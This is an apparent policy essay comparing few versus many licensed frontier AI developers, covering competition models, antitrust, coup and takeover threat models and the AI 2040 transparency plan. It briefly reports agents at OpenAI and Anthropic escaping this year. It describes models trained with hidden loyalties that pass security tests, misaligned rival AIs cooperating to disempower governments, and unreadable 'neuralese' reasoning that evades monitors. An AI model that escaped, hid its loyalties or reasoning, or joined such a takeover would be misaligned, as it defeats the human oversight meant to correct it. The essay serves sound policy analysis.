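A licence limit also makes AI more expensive for buyers. A standard model of competition, published by Augustin Cournot in 1838, gives a rough estimate of the increase. Suppose each unit of AI service costs $20 to supply, and the market price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units sold. Each developer decides how much to sell, given what the others are selling. With n identical developers, the price is (100 + 20n)/(n + 1) dollars, and each developer earns a profit of 6,400/(n + 1)² dollars.

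| Licensed developers | Price | Units sold | Profit of each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 3 | $40 | 60 | $400 | $1,200 |
| 4 | $36 | 64 | $256 | $1,024 |
| 30 | $23 | 77 | $7 | $200 |

Three licensed developers charge about 77% more than thirty would, but a third less than a monopoly would. The price falls by $20 when the number of licences rises from one to three, and by only about another $17 when it rises from three to thirty. This counts against licensing a single consortium, unless its members regulate its prices.

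An auction might not bring in anyone new. In the model, a fourth licence would be worth $256 to a newcomer, but the three existing developers would lose $144 each, or $432 together, if the newcomer got it. They could therefore afford to outbid the newcomer and leave the licence unused. The treaty could prevent this by limiting each company to one licence.

Cournot's model does not include development costs. At $1 billion for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, thirty developers would spend $30 billion on models that might differ very little, while three would spend $3 billion. Weaker models that anyone can download also limit what licence holders can charge.

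The loss of innovation is harder to estimate. Unlicensed companies could still build products on other developers' models, but fewer teams would look for new training methods. Part of that loss is intentional, since better methods make a model trained at the cap more dangerous. But having fewer teams would also slow work that makes AI safer or more useful. One paper in Forethought's series therefore argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage others, such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers can separate the two kinds of ability.

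### Capture and antitrust

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A licence limit makes this more likely because it gives a few companies large profits that depend on the limit. In the table, each of three developers would gain by spending up to $144 on lobbyists to keep out a fourth. People with no stake in the number of licences should therefore set it. Noah (2026) makes a similar point about American policy in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

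David Sacks's charge against Amodei's November plan concerns fixed costs. VandeHei and Allen report that he also said the plan would not work for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic currently spends on compute and infrastructure, but a quarter of the budget of a company that spends $200 million. Sacks's objection would be stronger against a limit on the number of licences, which Amodei's plan does not include, because a limit excludes even companies that can afford to comply. A limit that applied only near the compute cap would spare most custom models, though some safety advocates want rules for smaller models too, because users can download them and remove the safeguards.

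According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. This would keep the market open and avoid an approval process. But a company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the disasters that a licence limit is meant to prevent.

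Companies would also take a legal risk if they agreed among themselves to limit development. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's September essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least make them possible.

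Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not oppose asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation. American antitrust law generally protects such requests, even when the resulting rules reduce competition. A licence limit set by a treaty and a national statute would therefore be legally safer than an agreement between companies. Legislators would still need to define what licence holders may discuss, because three companies meeting about safety could also discuss prices.

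The American government has meanwhile moved towards licensing without such a statute. In June, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI, and by mid-October the administration had not published the framework that followed. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. Heath (2026) writes in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The system controls who may use new models but, as far as outsiders know, does not limit how many companies may train them.

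Under national quotas, each government would choose its own licence holders, and a government that didn't publish its criteria could use licences to reward political loyalty or punish a company that criticised it. Published criteria and a right to appeal would make this harder. The US Constitution may also limit such licensing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway.

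## Whether a few leaders or many rivals better prevent domination

Limiting the number of licences makes theft and accidents less likely, but it gives a few people a technology that could make them enormously powerful. They might use it for domination, meaning irreversible control over everyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes this as a small group using AI to disempower most people so thoroughly that the new order sustains itself. Anyone who fears domination more than accidents has a reason to want more groups to hold ceiling-level models, so that each can resist the others.

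### How a small group could take lasting control

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers with drones and robots that obey one person, and replace officials with AI systems that handle surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped with the seizure of power.

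The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to train the next generation of models to serve that person while appearing to obey the law. Those models would pass security tests and then help to design successors with the same hidden loyalty. If the army and the government bought them, the plot could reach many institutions at once, because an entire AI workforce can consist of copies of a few models.

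A third way to gain power is to keep the strongest model private and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computer systems. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a small lead could become decisive. The top companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same lead will mean a much larger gap in capability. If research became twelve times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would equal three years of progress at the old speed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests, in a scenario it calls speculative, that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.

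A training-compute cap makes this kind of runaway lead less likely, because the leader can't lawfully train ever larger models. The cap does less to stop a ruler from acquiring a loyal AI workforce, because AI may be able to replace censors, informers and drone pilots without surpassing human experts. A regime with such a workforce could use it to stay in power, which is why the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, expects the harm to last.

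### How likely it is, and who would do it

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the overall chance of reaching this outcome through aligned superintelligence is about 12%.

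Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because governments can notice a company's growing power and intervene.

These numbers are mostly judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can help keep the guesses consistent but can't make them accurate. The ranking of the routes deserves more confidence than the total, because governments clearly have armies and companies don't.

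If the ranking is right, adding more companies in one country may do little to prevent domination. This June, a single order from the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's best public model off the market. A president who could give such orders to every developer would control the industry, however many companies were in it.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single project with several competing ones. It doesn't assume a compute cap, but negotiators deciding whether to license one project or several would face much the same trade-offs.

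Merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could slow the race even without a merger and teams inside a single project might still compete. Rivalry also gives companies a reason to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

It is unclear how merging Western AI projects would affect the race with China. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but bureaucracy might slow the merged project. China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If the United States had created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

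A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to secure and more government help. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think it might do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive.

The clearest effect of a single Western project would be to concentrate power. Nobody else in the West would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose the project's abuses, and secret loyalties in its models would be easier to hide. Companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive, but a single project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. Its designers could require it to share access and accept outside checks, but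 Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it was powerful enough.

They tentatively conclude that centralisation is probably bad on balance because it risks concentrating power. They stress that this is very uncertain, and that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. They would change their minds if only a single project could keep its models secure, or if regulation proved unable to restrain competing companies. Their conclusion also depends on their view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project.

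Under a working cap, pooling chips would no longer allow a larger training run, so a merger would gain less speed and China would have less reason to respond. The concern about power would remain, because the merged project would still be the West's only source of ceiling-level models. The market may also have room for more developers under a cap, because training runs would stop growing. Hadshar and Davidson note that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their costs.

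### The case for a democratic lead

Another way to prevent domination is to keep the strongest models in countries where voters and courts can restrain whoever holds them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case for the United States and its allies. The argument rests on several claims that can be judged separately.

The paper argues that whichever political system builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use. This is plausible if most countries buy their AI from the leader, but less so once followers reach the ceiling, because they can then run their own models under their own rules.

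It also argues that AI would strengthen authoritarian rule by replacing the people who carry out repression. Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and China exports such tools to other autocrats. But this argument concerns how governments use AI, and an American lead would do little to protect people in China, since a model two years behind the frontier might be good enough to censor them.

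Democracies are not immune either, so a lead held by democracies protects people only for as long as the leading country remains a democracy. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. The second of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate also begins in a democracy.

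On military power, Anthropic argues that the government controlling a new model could put it to use within weeks, and that strong AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Its best evidence is that the makers of Firefox, with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built the model first, Beijing would have had the first chance to exploit such bugs. The example shows that even a short lead matters in cybersecurity, but not that it would let one nuclear power dominate another.

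The plan also requires the democracies to keep their lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By another estimate, tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, so the plan depends on stopping the smuggling, remote use of chips and distillation that several years of controls have not stopped.

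Finally, Anthropic expects a large lead to make AI safer by relieving companies of the pressure to rush and by improving the prospects for talks with China. But the leaders would still have to choose to spend their extra time on safety, and few have done so in the past. Beijing has already denounced the wish for an American lead as hegemony and has little reason to sign a treaty that makes the lead permanent. If the treaty instead lets followers catch up, the lead ends when they reach the compute cap.

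Forethought defends democratic control in a different way, without relying on trust in any one democracy. It argues that if the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, a coalition is safer than a single country because its members can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. Forethought is less keen on including every country. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

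The note also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding one-person rule. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from several hundred million to the whole world is only about a tenfold increase. But this leaves out consent. The roughly seven billion people outside the coalition might object to its rule even if every moral view they held had supporters inside it.

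### What nuclear weapons suggest about many rivals

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear states might be better, because the spread of such a dangerous technology could keep the peace. He reasoned that nuclear war would be so destructive that leaders would avoid anything that might start one. Even a weak state could deter a strong one with a small arsenal, because an attacker could not be sure of destroying every warhead. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Waltz believed that a nuclear Iraq would be more cautious than a non-nuclear one.

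A later book, Waltz and Sagan's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, sets this view against Scott Sagan's view that more nuclear-armed states will make things worse. Sagan argues that the organisations that control the weapons don't always do what a rational state would. Deterrence requires that nobody attack a rival before its arsenal is ready, that some weapons can survive a first strike, and that nobody launches one by accident or without permission. American experience casts doubt on whether states can meet the last condition. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the US Air Force went ahead with a missile test launch from California, and crews in Montana gave themselves the ability to launch their missiles independently.

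Events in South Asia give each side some support. India and Pakistan have not used nuclear weapons since both tested them in 1998, but they fought a limited war the following year, and India bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Supporters of a small group of AI leaders face the same difficulty as Waltz, since a single leader gaining permanent control would prove them wrong.

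Waltz's argument about weak states applies poorly to AI. One warhead can destroy a city, so a country with 50 can deter one with 5,000. A copy of a ceiling-level model doesn't put a small state on a similar footing, because a state with more chips can run more copies, find more flaws and repair its own systems faster. The argument would apply better if ceiling-level models made devastating attacks easy, but then criminals could carry them out too, and the threat of losing a city wouldn't deter them.

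Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. A missile's path shows where it came from, but a government might spend months tracing a cyberattack, especially if thirty states had models that could have carried it out. After Hiroshima, leaders understood what a nuclear bomb would do, while experts still disagree about what a model above the ceiling would do.

Waltz expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly. He counted seven nuclear states after the first 35 years, an average of one every five years. That pace gave existing powers time to adapt to each newcomer. In AI, the closest followers are months behind, so under open entry many holders of frontier AI could emerge within a few years. Governments that hoped for Waltz's kind of stability would need to admit them more slowly.

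Sagan's side of the debate applies better to AI. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic ordered this year's escapes by their agents, and more organisations will produce more failures of this kind. Sagan's worry about attacks on a newcomer also applies, since a leader might sabotage a follower that was about to reach the ceiling.

Even if deterrence works between two rivals, it may not work among many. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that a world of regional nuclear rivalries could become unmanageable in a way the Cold War did not. A state that builds up its forces against one neighbour may alarm another. AI has no regional limits, because a model can attack a distant computer as easily as a nearby one.

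### Number and balance

The number of holders shows how many places a model could escape from, but it says little about whether they can restrain one another. A better measure for that purpose is the effective number of holders, which economists and political scientists use to describe markets and party systems. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the holders' shares of the total, then

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …).

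If all the shares are equal, this measure is the number of holders. It gets closer to one as the shares become more unequal. The table uses invented shares of the world's AI compute.

| Shares of compute | Holders | Effective number | Rivals that must unite to outmatch the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with a third each | 3 | 3.0 | 2 |
| One with 70%, thirty with 1% each | 31 | 2.0 | Impossible |
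| One with 40%, six with 10% each | 7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Thirty with equal shares | 30 | 30.0 | 2 |

In the second row, the thirty small holders cannot match the giant even if they all work together. Admitting ten more with 1% each would not change that if their shares came from the other small holders. In the third row, the six smaller holders can match the giant, but only if five of them agree. Each may hope that the others will bear the burden of resisting, and the giant can offer one or two of them a private deal.

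The actual distribution looks more like the second row. With 72% of the compute in the United States and 10% in China, the effective number of states is between 1.8 and 1.9, no matter how the rest of the world divides the remaining 18%. If five American companies held equal parts of the American share and acted independently, the effective number would be between seven and nine. The world therefore has about two centres of power or about eight, depending largely on how much control the US government has over the companies.

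States can use sources of power other than compute to restrain the leader. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential chip-making parts, until the leader gave them access to its model weights. The Netherlands might have more influence through ASML than through its own frontier developer. A large coalition of democracies would be harder to restrain, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer strong rivals outside. The features that protect a coalition's members from one another could therefore make it more dangerous to everyone else.

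A few equal leaders may also decide to cooperate against everyone else. A standard model of price-fixing shows why this is easier in a small group. Suppose n companies share a monopoly profit equally each year. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a company values next year's profit at a fraction d of this year's, it keeps to the agreement when

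1 ÷ [n(1 − d)] ≥ 1, which means d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three companies, d must be at least 0.67, and with thirty, at least 0.97. Three leaders would therefore find it much easier than thirty to keep an agreement to divide markets, or to support a friendly government in return for protection. The same calculation applies to useful agreements, so the large numbers that prevent thirty developers from conspiring may also prevent them from keeping a promise to slow down.

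Governments could spread power without adding developers by widening access to the models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several parties and have auditors look for secret loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Cotra proposes that companies sell any model they use internally and train their models to put obeying the law above obeying the company. She adds that an outsider would have to check that the company complied.

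These measures would suit a treaty with few licences, but they depend on the licence holders continuing to provide access. Hadshar and Davidson propose a stronger version, in which a market leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Buyers could keep using these models even if the leader cut them off. However, each sale would give another rival a fairly strong model, which would increase the risks of misuse and theft.

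### Domination by people and loss of control to AI

So far this section has assumed that AI systems do what their controllers want. If they don't, adding rivals may fail to protect anyone, because the systems themselves may end up in control. Cotra notes that keeping several companies at the same level would restrain each of them, but that a tighter race would leave less time to make AI safe.

Rival AI systems might not restrain one another either. Cotra describes a future in which the American and Chinese armed forces both depend on AI, because only AI can defend against the other side's AI. If both sides' systems were misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. A balance of power between the two states would not prevent this if neither state controlled its own AI systems.

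Competition could also weaken human control without any AI system seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. A company that replaces its workers with cheaper AI can outcompete one that refuses to, and a government that lets AI make its decisions may outmanoeuvre one that waits for committees to decide. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether their citizens prospered. Having many rivals makes this worse, because each fears that the others will go first. A single world project could slow the process if its leaders wanted to.

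A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how the two dangers can favour different numbers of developers. Suppose that the chance of domination over the life of a treaty is 20%/n with n equal developers, so it is 20% with one developer and 10% with two. Suppose also that each developer separately has a probability q of losing control of its AI with catastrophic results. The table adds the two risks.

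| Equal developers | Total risk if q = 0.1% | Total risk if q = 1% | Total risk if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 9% | 27% |
| 14 | 2.8% | 15% | 53% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 27% | 79% |

The best number of developers is close to the square root of 20%/q, which gives 14 when q is 0.1%, four or five when it is 1%, and two when it is 5%. Much of the disagreement between supporters of few and many developers may therefore come from different estimates of how hard AI is to control. The formula overstates the benefit of having many developers because it assumes that they are all equally strong and independent. If they share the same flaws, however, their failures would overlap, and the formula would also overstate the risk of adding more developers.

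The distinction between people using AI to seize power and AI systems seizing it themselves matters for choosing safeguards. Auditors who found that a model secretly served its company's chief executive would want other developers to be able to compete with that company, but if the model served nobody, they would have a reason to stop all developers from training more like it. Some people think the distinction matters little. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the 80,000 Hours article, mentions two of their objections, that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power and that most of the future's value would be lost either way. The two kinds of takeover can overlap. For example, a ruler who replaces the army with loyal robots has removed the people who could have refused an order, and will have nobody to turn to if the robots stop obeying.

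## Open entry with shared research: the AI 2040 proposal

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the fullest proposal for letting many rivals catch up without letting any get far ahead. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China slow AI down together, make nearly all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. American leaders make the choices the team thinks best, while other governments act as the team expects they would. The team's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and *Plan A* tries to show how the world could avoid both.

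### From the deal to the shared ceiling

In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, after Washington concludes from a series of alarming models that it cannot control AI while each side fears losing the race. China agrees partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both cheat whenever they can.

All large-scale training stops for about six months. Chip designers and factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries monitor the designers and factories. The governments trace the chips already in use and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing the monitoring equipment would take one or two years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview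 with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

When training resumes, companies have to publish their research, so followers can copy the leaders' methods and the leaders cannot pull away. Kokotajlo says the plan needs no separate scheme to help latecomers, because slow progress and open research are enough for them to catch up.

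The ceiling applies to capability, not FLOP. From the early 2030s, both countries raise it at the same time and rate, and existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models up to it. Most of the improvement comes from larger training runs, because governments can count chips but can't undo the discovery of a new algorithm. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at this level spend years working out how to make more capable systems safe, and the pause can continue indefinitely if they haven't succeeded.

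Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons why Plan A doesn't stop at a low level and stay there: arms control treaties tend to fall apart within a few decades, a hidden project gets more dangerous the longer it runs, and better chips and algorithms eventually bring dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory. MIRI's draft treaty tries to stop that technical progress, while Plan A tries to finish the safety work first.

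### What companies would publish

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes the publishing rule, called total research transparency. The plan divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, who can send any request but get only the model's output. Research data centres do all the training and experiments, and only these are open to the public.

Inside a research data centre, the code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning go into a database that anyone may ask to see. Weights, some training data and some training settings go into a second database that no human, including the company's own staff, can read. Anyone can buy computing time in the data centre and run experiments on an unfinished model, with the same access as the company's researchers.

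To keep the weights from leaking out with the research, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. Users bid for this capacity at auction, and everything that leaves is also published online. The speed limit would not be enough by itself, because a one-terabyte file, the size of today's leading open models, would get out in less than 12 days. Stealing the weights over the network would take decades, as Astral Codex Ten says it would, only if the models were hundreds of times as large. Publishing the data may protect the weights better than the speed limit does, because a thief would have to disguise the file from public inspection.

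The team considered three arrangements with more secrecy and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under each. The table's last column shows how much more efficient a hidden project's training would become if open research made training ten times as efficient. The percentages apply to the logarithm of the gain, so 67% of a tenfold gain is 10^0.67, or about 4.7.

| Arrangement | What the public sees | Progress that leaks | Hidden project's gain |
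|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% | 4.7 times |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved | 47% | 3.0 times |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors may not leave the site | 14% | 1.4 times |
| No large-scale AI research | Nothing new to see | None | None |

The team calls these estimates very rough and says it has no security experts. If the estimates are about right, publishing everything would help a hidden project only about 1.6 times as much as publishing filtered reports, because researchers who go home in the evening take most of the ideas with them. Keeping the ideas secret would require confining the researchers to the sites.

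### Why the plan welcomes catch-up

The team fears a monopoly almost as much as losing control of AI. Kokotajlo doesn't want "a few giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs", or by one president. If many companies in many countries had similar models, customers could leave a company that served them badly, and people whose government fed them propaganda might get the truth from a foreign model. Open records would also make it much harder to train secret loyalties into a model, unless the American and Chinese governments agreed to hide them.

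Publication also reduces the reward for racing. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the example of models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in words. Many researchers want to keep reasoning readable because it helps them catch a model planning something harmful. Today each company still has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival does it first. If every company could see and copy its rivals' work, none would gain much by going first. A follower that can copy the leader's discoveries also has less need to gamble, which partly answers the worry that information makes a close race more reckless.

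But a company that discovers something can still be the first to use it. One reader raised this in the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan's announcement, and another pointed out that researchers may work harder when they can publish, as academics do. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's designers, has conceded that the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come mainly from regulation. Open research makes that regulation easier to enforce.

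The team's main reason for openness is better regulation. When companies keep their research secret, the only experts who can advise a regulator on the newest models work for the companies it regulates. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, the evaluator Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls working on METR's study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to show in advance how each question bore on that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers checked the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when outsiders saw it, they raised points the group had missed.

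Cotra thinks full transparency would make the right rules far easier to work out and enforce. Regulators would not need to define every forbidden practice precisely, because rival companies' researchers could spot violations and would have a strong incentive to report them. But governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects a weaker system based on outside audits. Cotra's preference for full transparency over audits is more credible because Cotra's own job is to develop them.

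Openness could also discourage some safety work. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* admits that a company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it had to publish embarrassing results.

### Misuse and the ban on open weights

Kokotajlo ranks misuse by criminals and other weak actors last among five dangers from superintelligence, after unemployment, world war, concentrated power and loss of control. He makes an exception for biological weapons, because attackers may have a lasting advantage over defenders.

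The plan therefore makes algorithms public but forbids publishing the weights of a frontier model. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the team's reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, explains that someone with the weights needs little computing power to strip out a model's refusals, while someone with only the code has to train a whole model. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a second reason from the plan. On the team's default forecast, a hidden project that stole or downloaded a model as good as the best human experts might be only two months from superintelligence.

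Companies would also supervise more dangerous uses of their models more closely. AI systems that do AI research would run only inside the research data centres. Systems that design robots, chips or anything relevant to engineered pandemics would run elsewhere, but companies would keep full records. Chatbots and most business software could run without records if the model was behind the frontier.

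It is unclear how much the plan depends on the ban. One of the plan's designers has said that it would still work tolerably without the ban. The designer thinks terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, but that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. This is a surprising concession, and anyone who worries more about misuse than the team does will find it hard to accept.

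The ban also has a drawback for auditors. The team argued that outsiders can check training code and data more easily than weights, but a reader replied that many current methods for studying a model's inner workings need only its weights. The team then acknowledged that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AI systems could inspect it fully. Neither the ban nor the audits would affect open models that people have already downloaded. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A* announcement warned that newly published techniques might make those models dangerous.

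### What other states would get

Each government would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator above it. The deal would begin with the United States and China and later include every state with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. In return for following the rules, these states would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth AI produces. Their companies could also use the published research to reach the frontier, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty never offered states without nuclear weapons a way to catch up.

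They would have much less say over the rules. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers who sort of vote but don't really, and regards the benefits as a nice gesture that the deal doesn't strictly need. A country whose economy came to depend on the arrangement would therefore have little guarantee that the benefits would continue.

The deal would have to cover economic growth as well. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore limits growth and confines the fastest AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties can monitor. Readers may find it absurd that even the slower economy doubles every year, but the plan's rules on chips and research don't depend on such fast growth.

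### Who decides what is too dangerous

The plan specifies how governments would detect a dangerous practice but not how they would agree to ban it. In the scenario, a practice is banned if most nations consider it unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. One critic objected that treaties normally exist to replace such haggling with a procedure, and that two rivals would be unlikely to expose their economies to each other without one. A procedure would be hard to agree on, because China would not want America's allies to outvote it and the United States would not want to lose a tie-break. The team replied that it had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better design, and thinks open research with ad hoc bargaining is still better than the status quo. The team may be right about that, but its reply doesn't explain why the two governments would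 sign.

Catch-up makes this problem worse because every dispute would involve more companies and regulators. A reader of the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that seems to make its model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and hundreds of other complaints to handle. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that the technique may make models more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten war over it. The reader guessed that such a system could slow progress by at most half. The team hopes that AI advisers would make governments more competent.

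The same critic worried about the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Governments can detect an incoming missile by radar, but they might have to rely on experts who disagree to learn whether a rival had begun a dangerous training run. Either government could also use the threat in an unrelated dispute, particularly if it thought the other's economy depended more on AI.

### Surveillance and abuse of power

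Inspectors would verify what data centres are doing with equipment that can read the traffic inside them, including customers' conversations with AI. The plan would guarantee that nobody keeps records of what runs on a set amount of computing power, equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide. That is about 0.5% of what companies had sold by the end of 2025, and would be a far smaller share later. A larger amount could run with only occasional recording, and the rest would have neither protection. Because open weights would be banned, people could not avoid this monitoring by running a new frontier model on their own machines.

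The critic compared this to giving the government access to every file on every computer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who accepts that the plan has anti-authoritarian aims but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". The team replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did. It also said the plan could allow much more private use. Companies with equally capable models might compete on privacy, but they could not offer more than the treaty allowed.

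A related objection is that governments able to carry out the plan could carry out a more selfish version. They could keep the monitoring but drop the privacy rules, or agree to shut everyone else out. The team answered that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less dangerous than one dictator. It also argued that an American president can already block a model's release without explaining why, whereas open research would let courts and the public judge whether the model was dangerous. The point about the president's existing powers is fair, but it doesn't remove the objection. The team accepts that its plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now.

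### Help for hidden projects

Hidden projects would benefit from the published algorithms. By the earlier formula, 500,000 hidden chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. If leaked research made training 4.7 times as efficient, the run would take about 12 days. One reader of the announcement instead wanted to restrict knowledge of advanced methods to researchers with a security clearance and to station American and Chinese officials permanently in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then know the secrets and could each use them secretly. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if governments had the will, but feared that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

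The team's main defence is to discover fewer algorithms, and it prefers some leakage to bad regulation. Forethought also worries about algorithms that companies discover and governments then ban. These would still be public, so a state that broke the deal could use all of them at once. And if the deal collapsed, China would be much closer to the American frontier than it is now, with an industrial base that might let it win the race that followed. Forethought still sympathises with the plan, because it thinks the lower risk of an AI takeover outweighs this danger.

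AI 2040 says that full transparency isn't essential to the plan and that filtered reports would also work. But followers would then catch up more slowly, so a government that chose filtered reports to protect secrets would give up part of what makes the plan attractive to other states.

### Whether governments would agree

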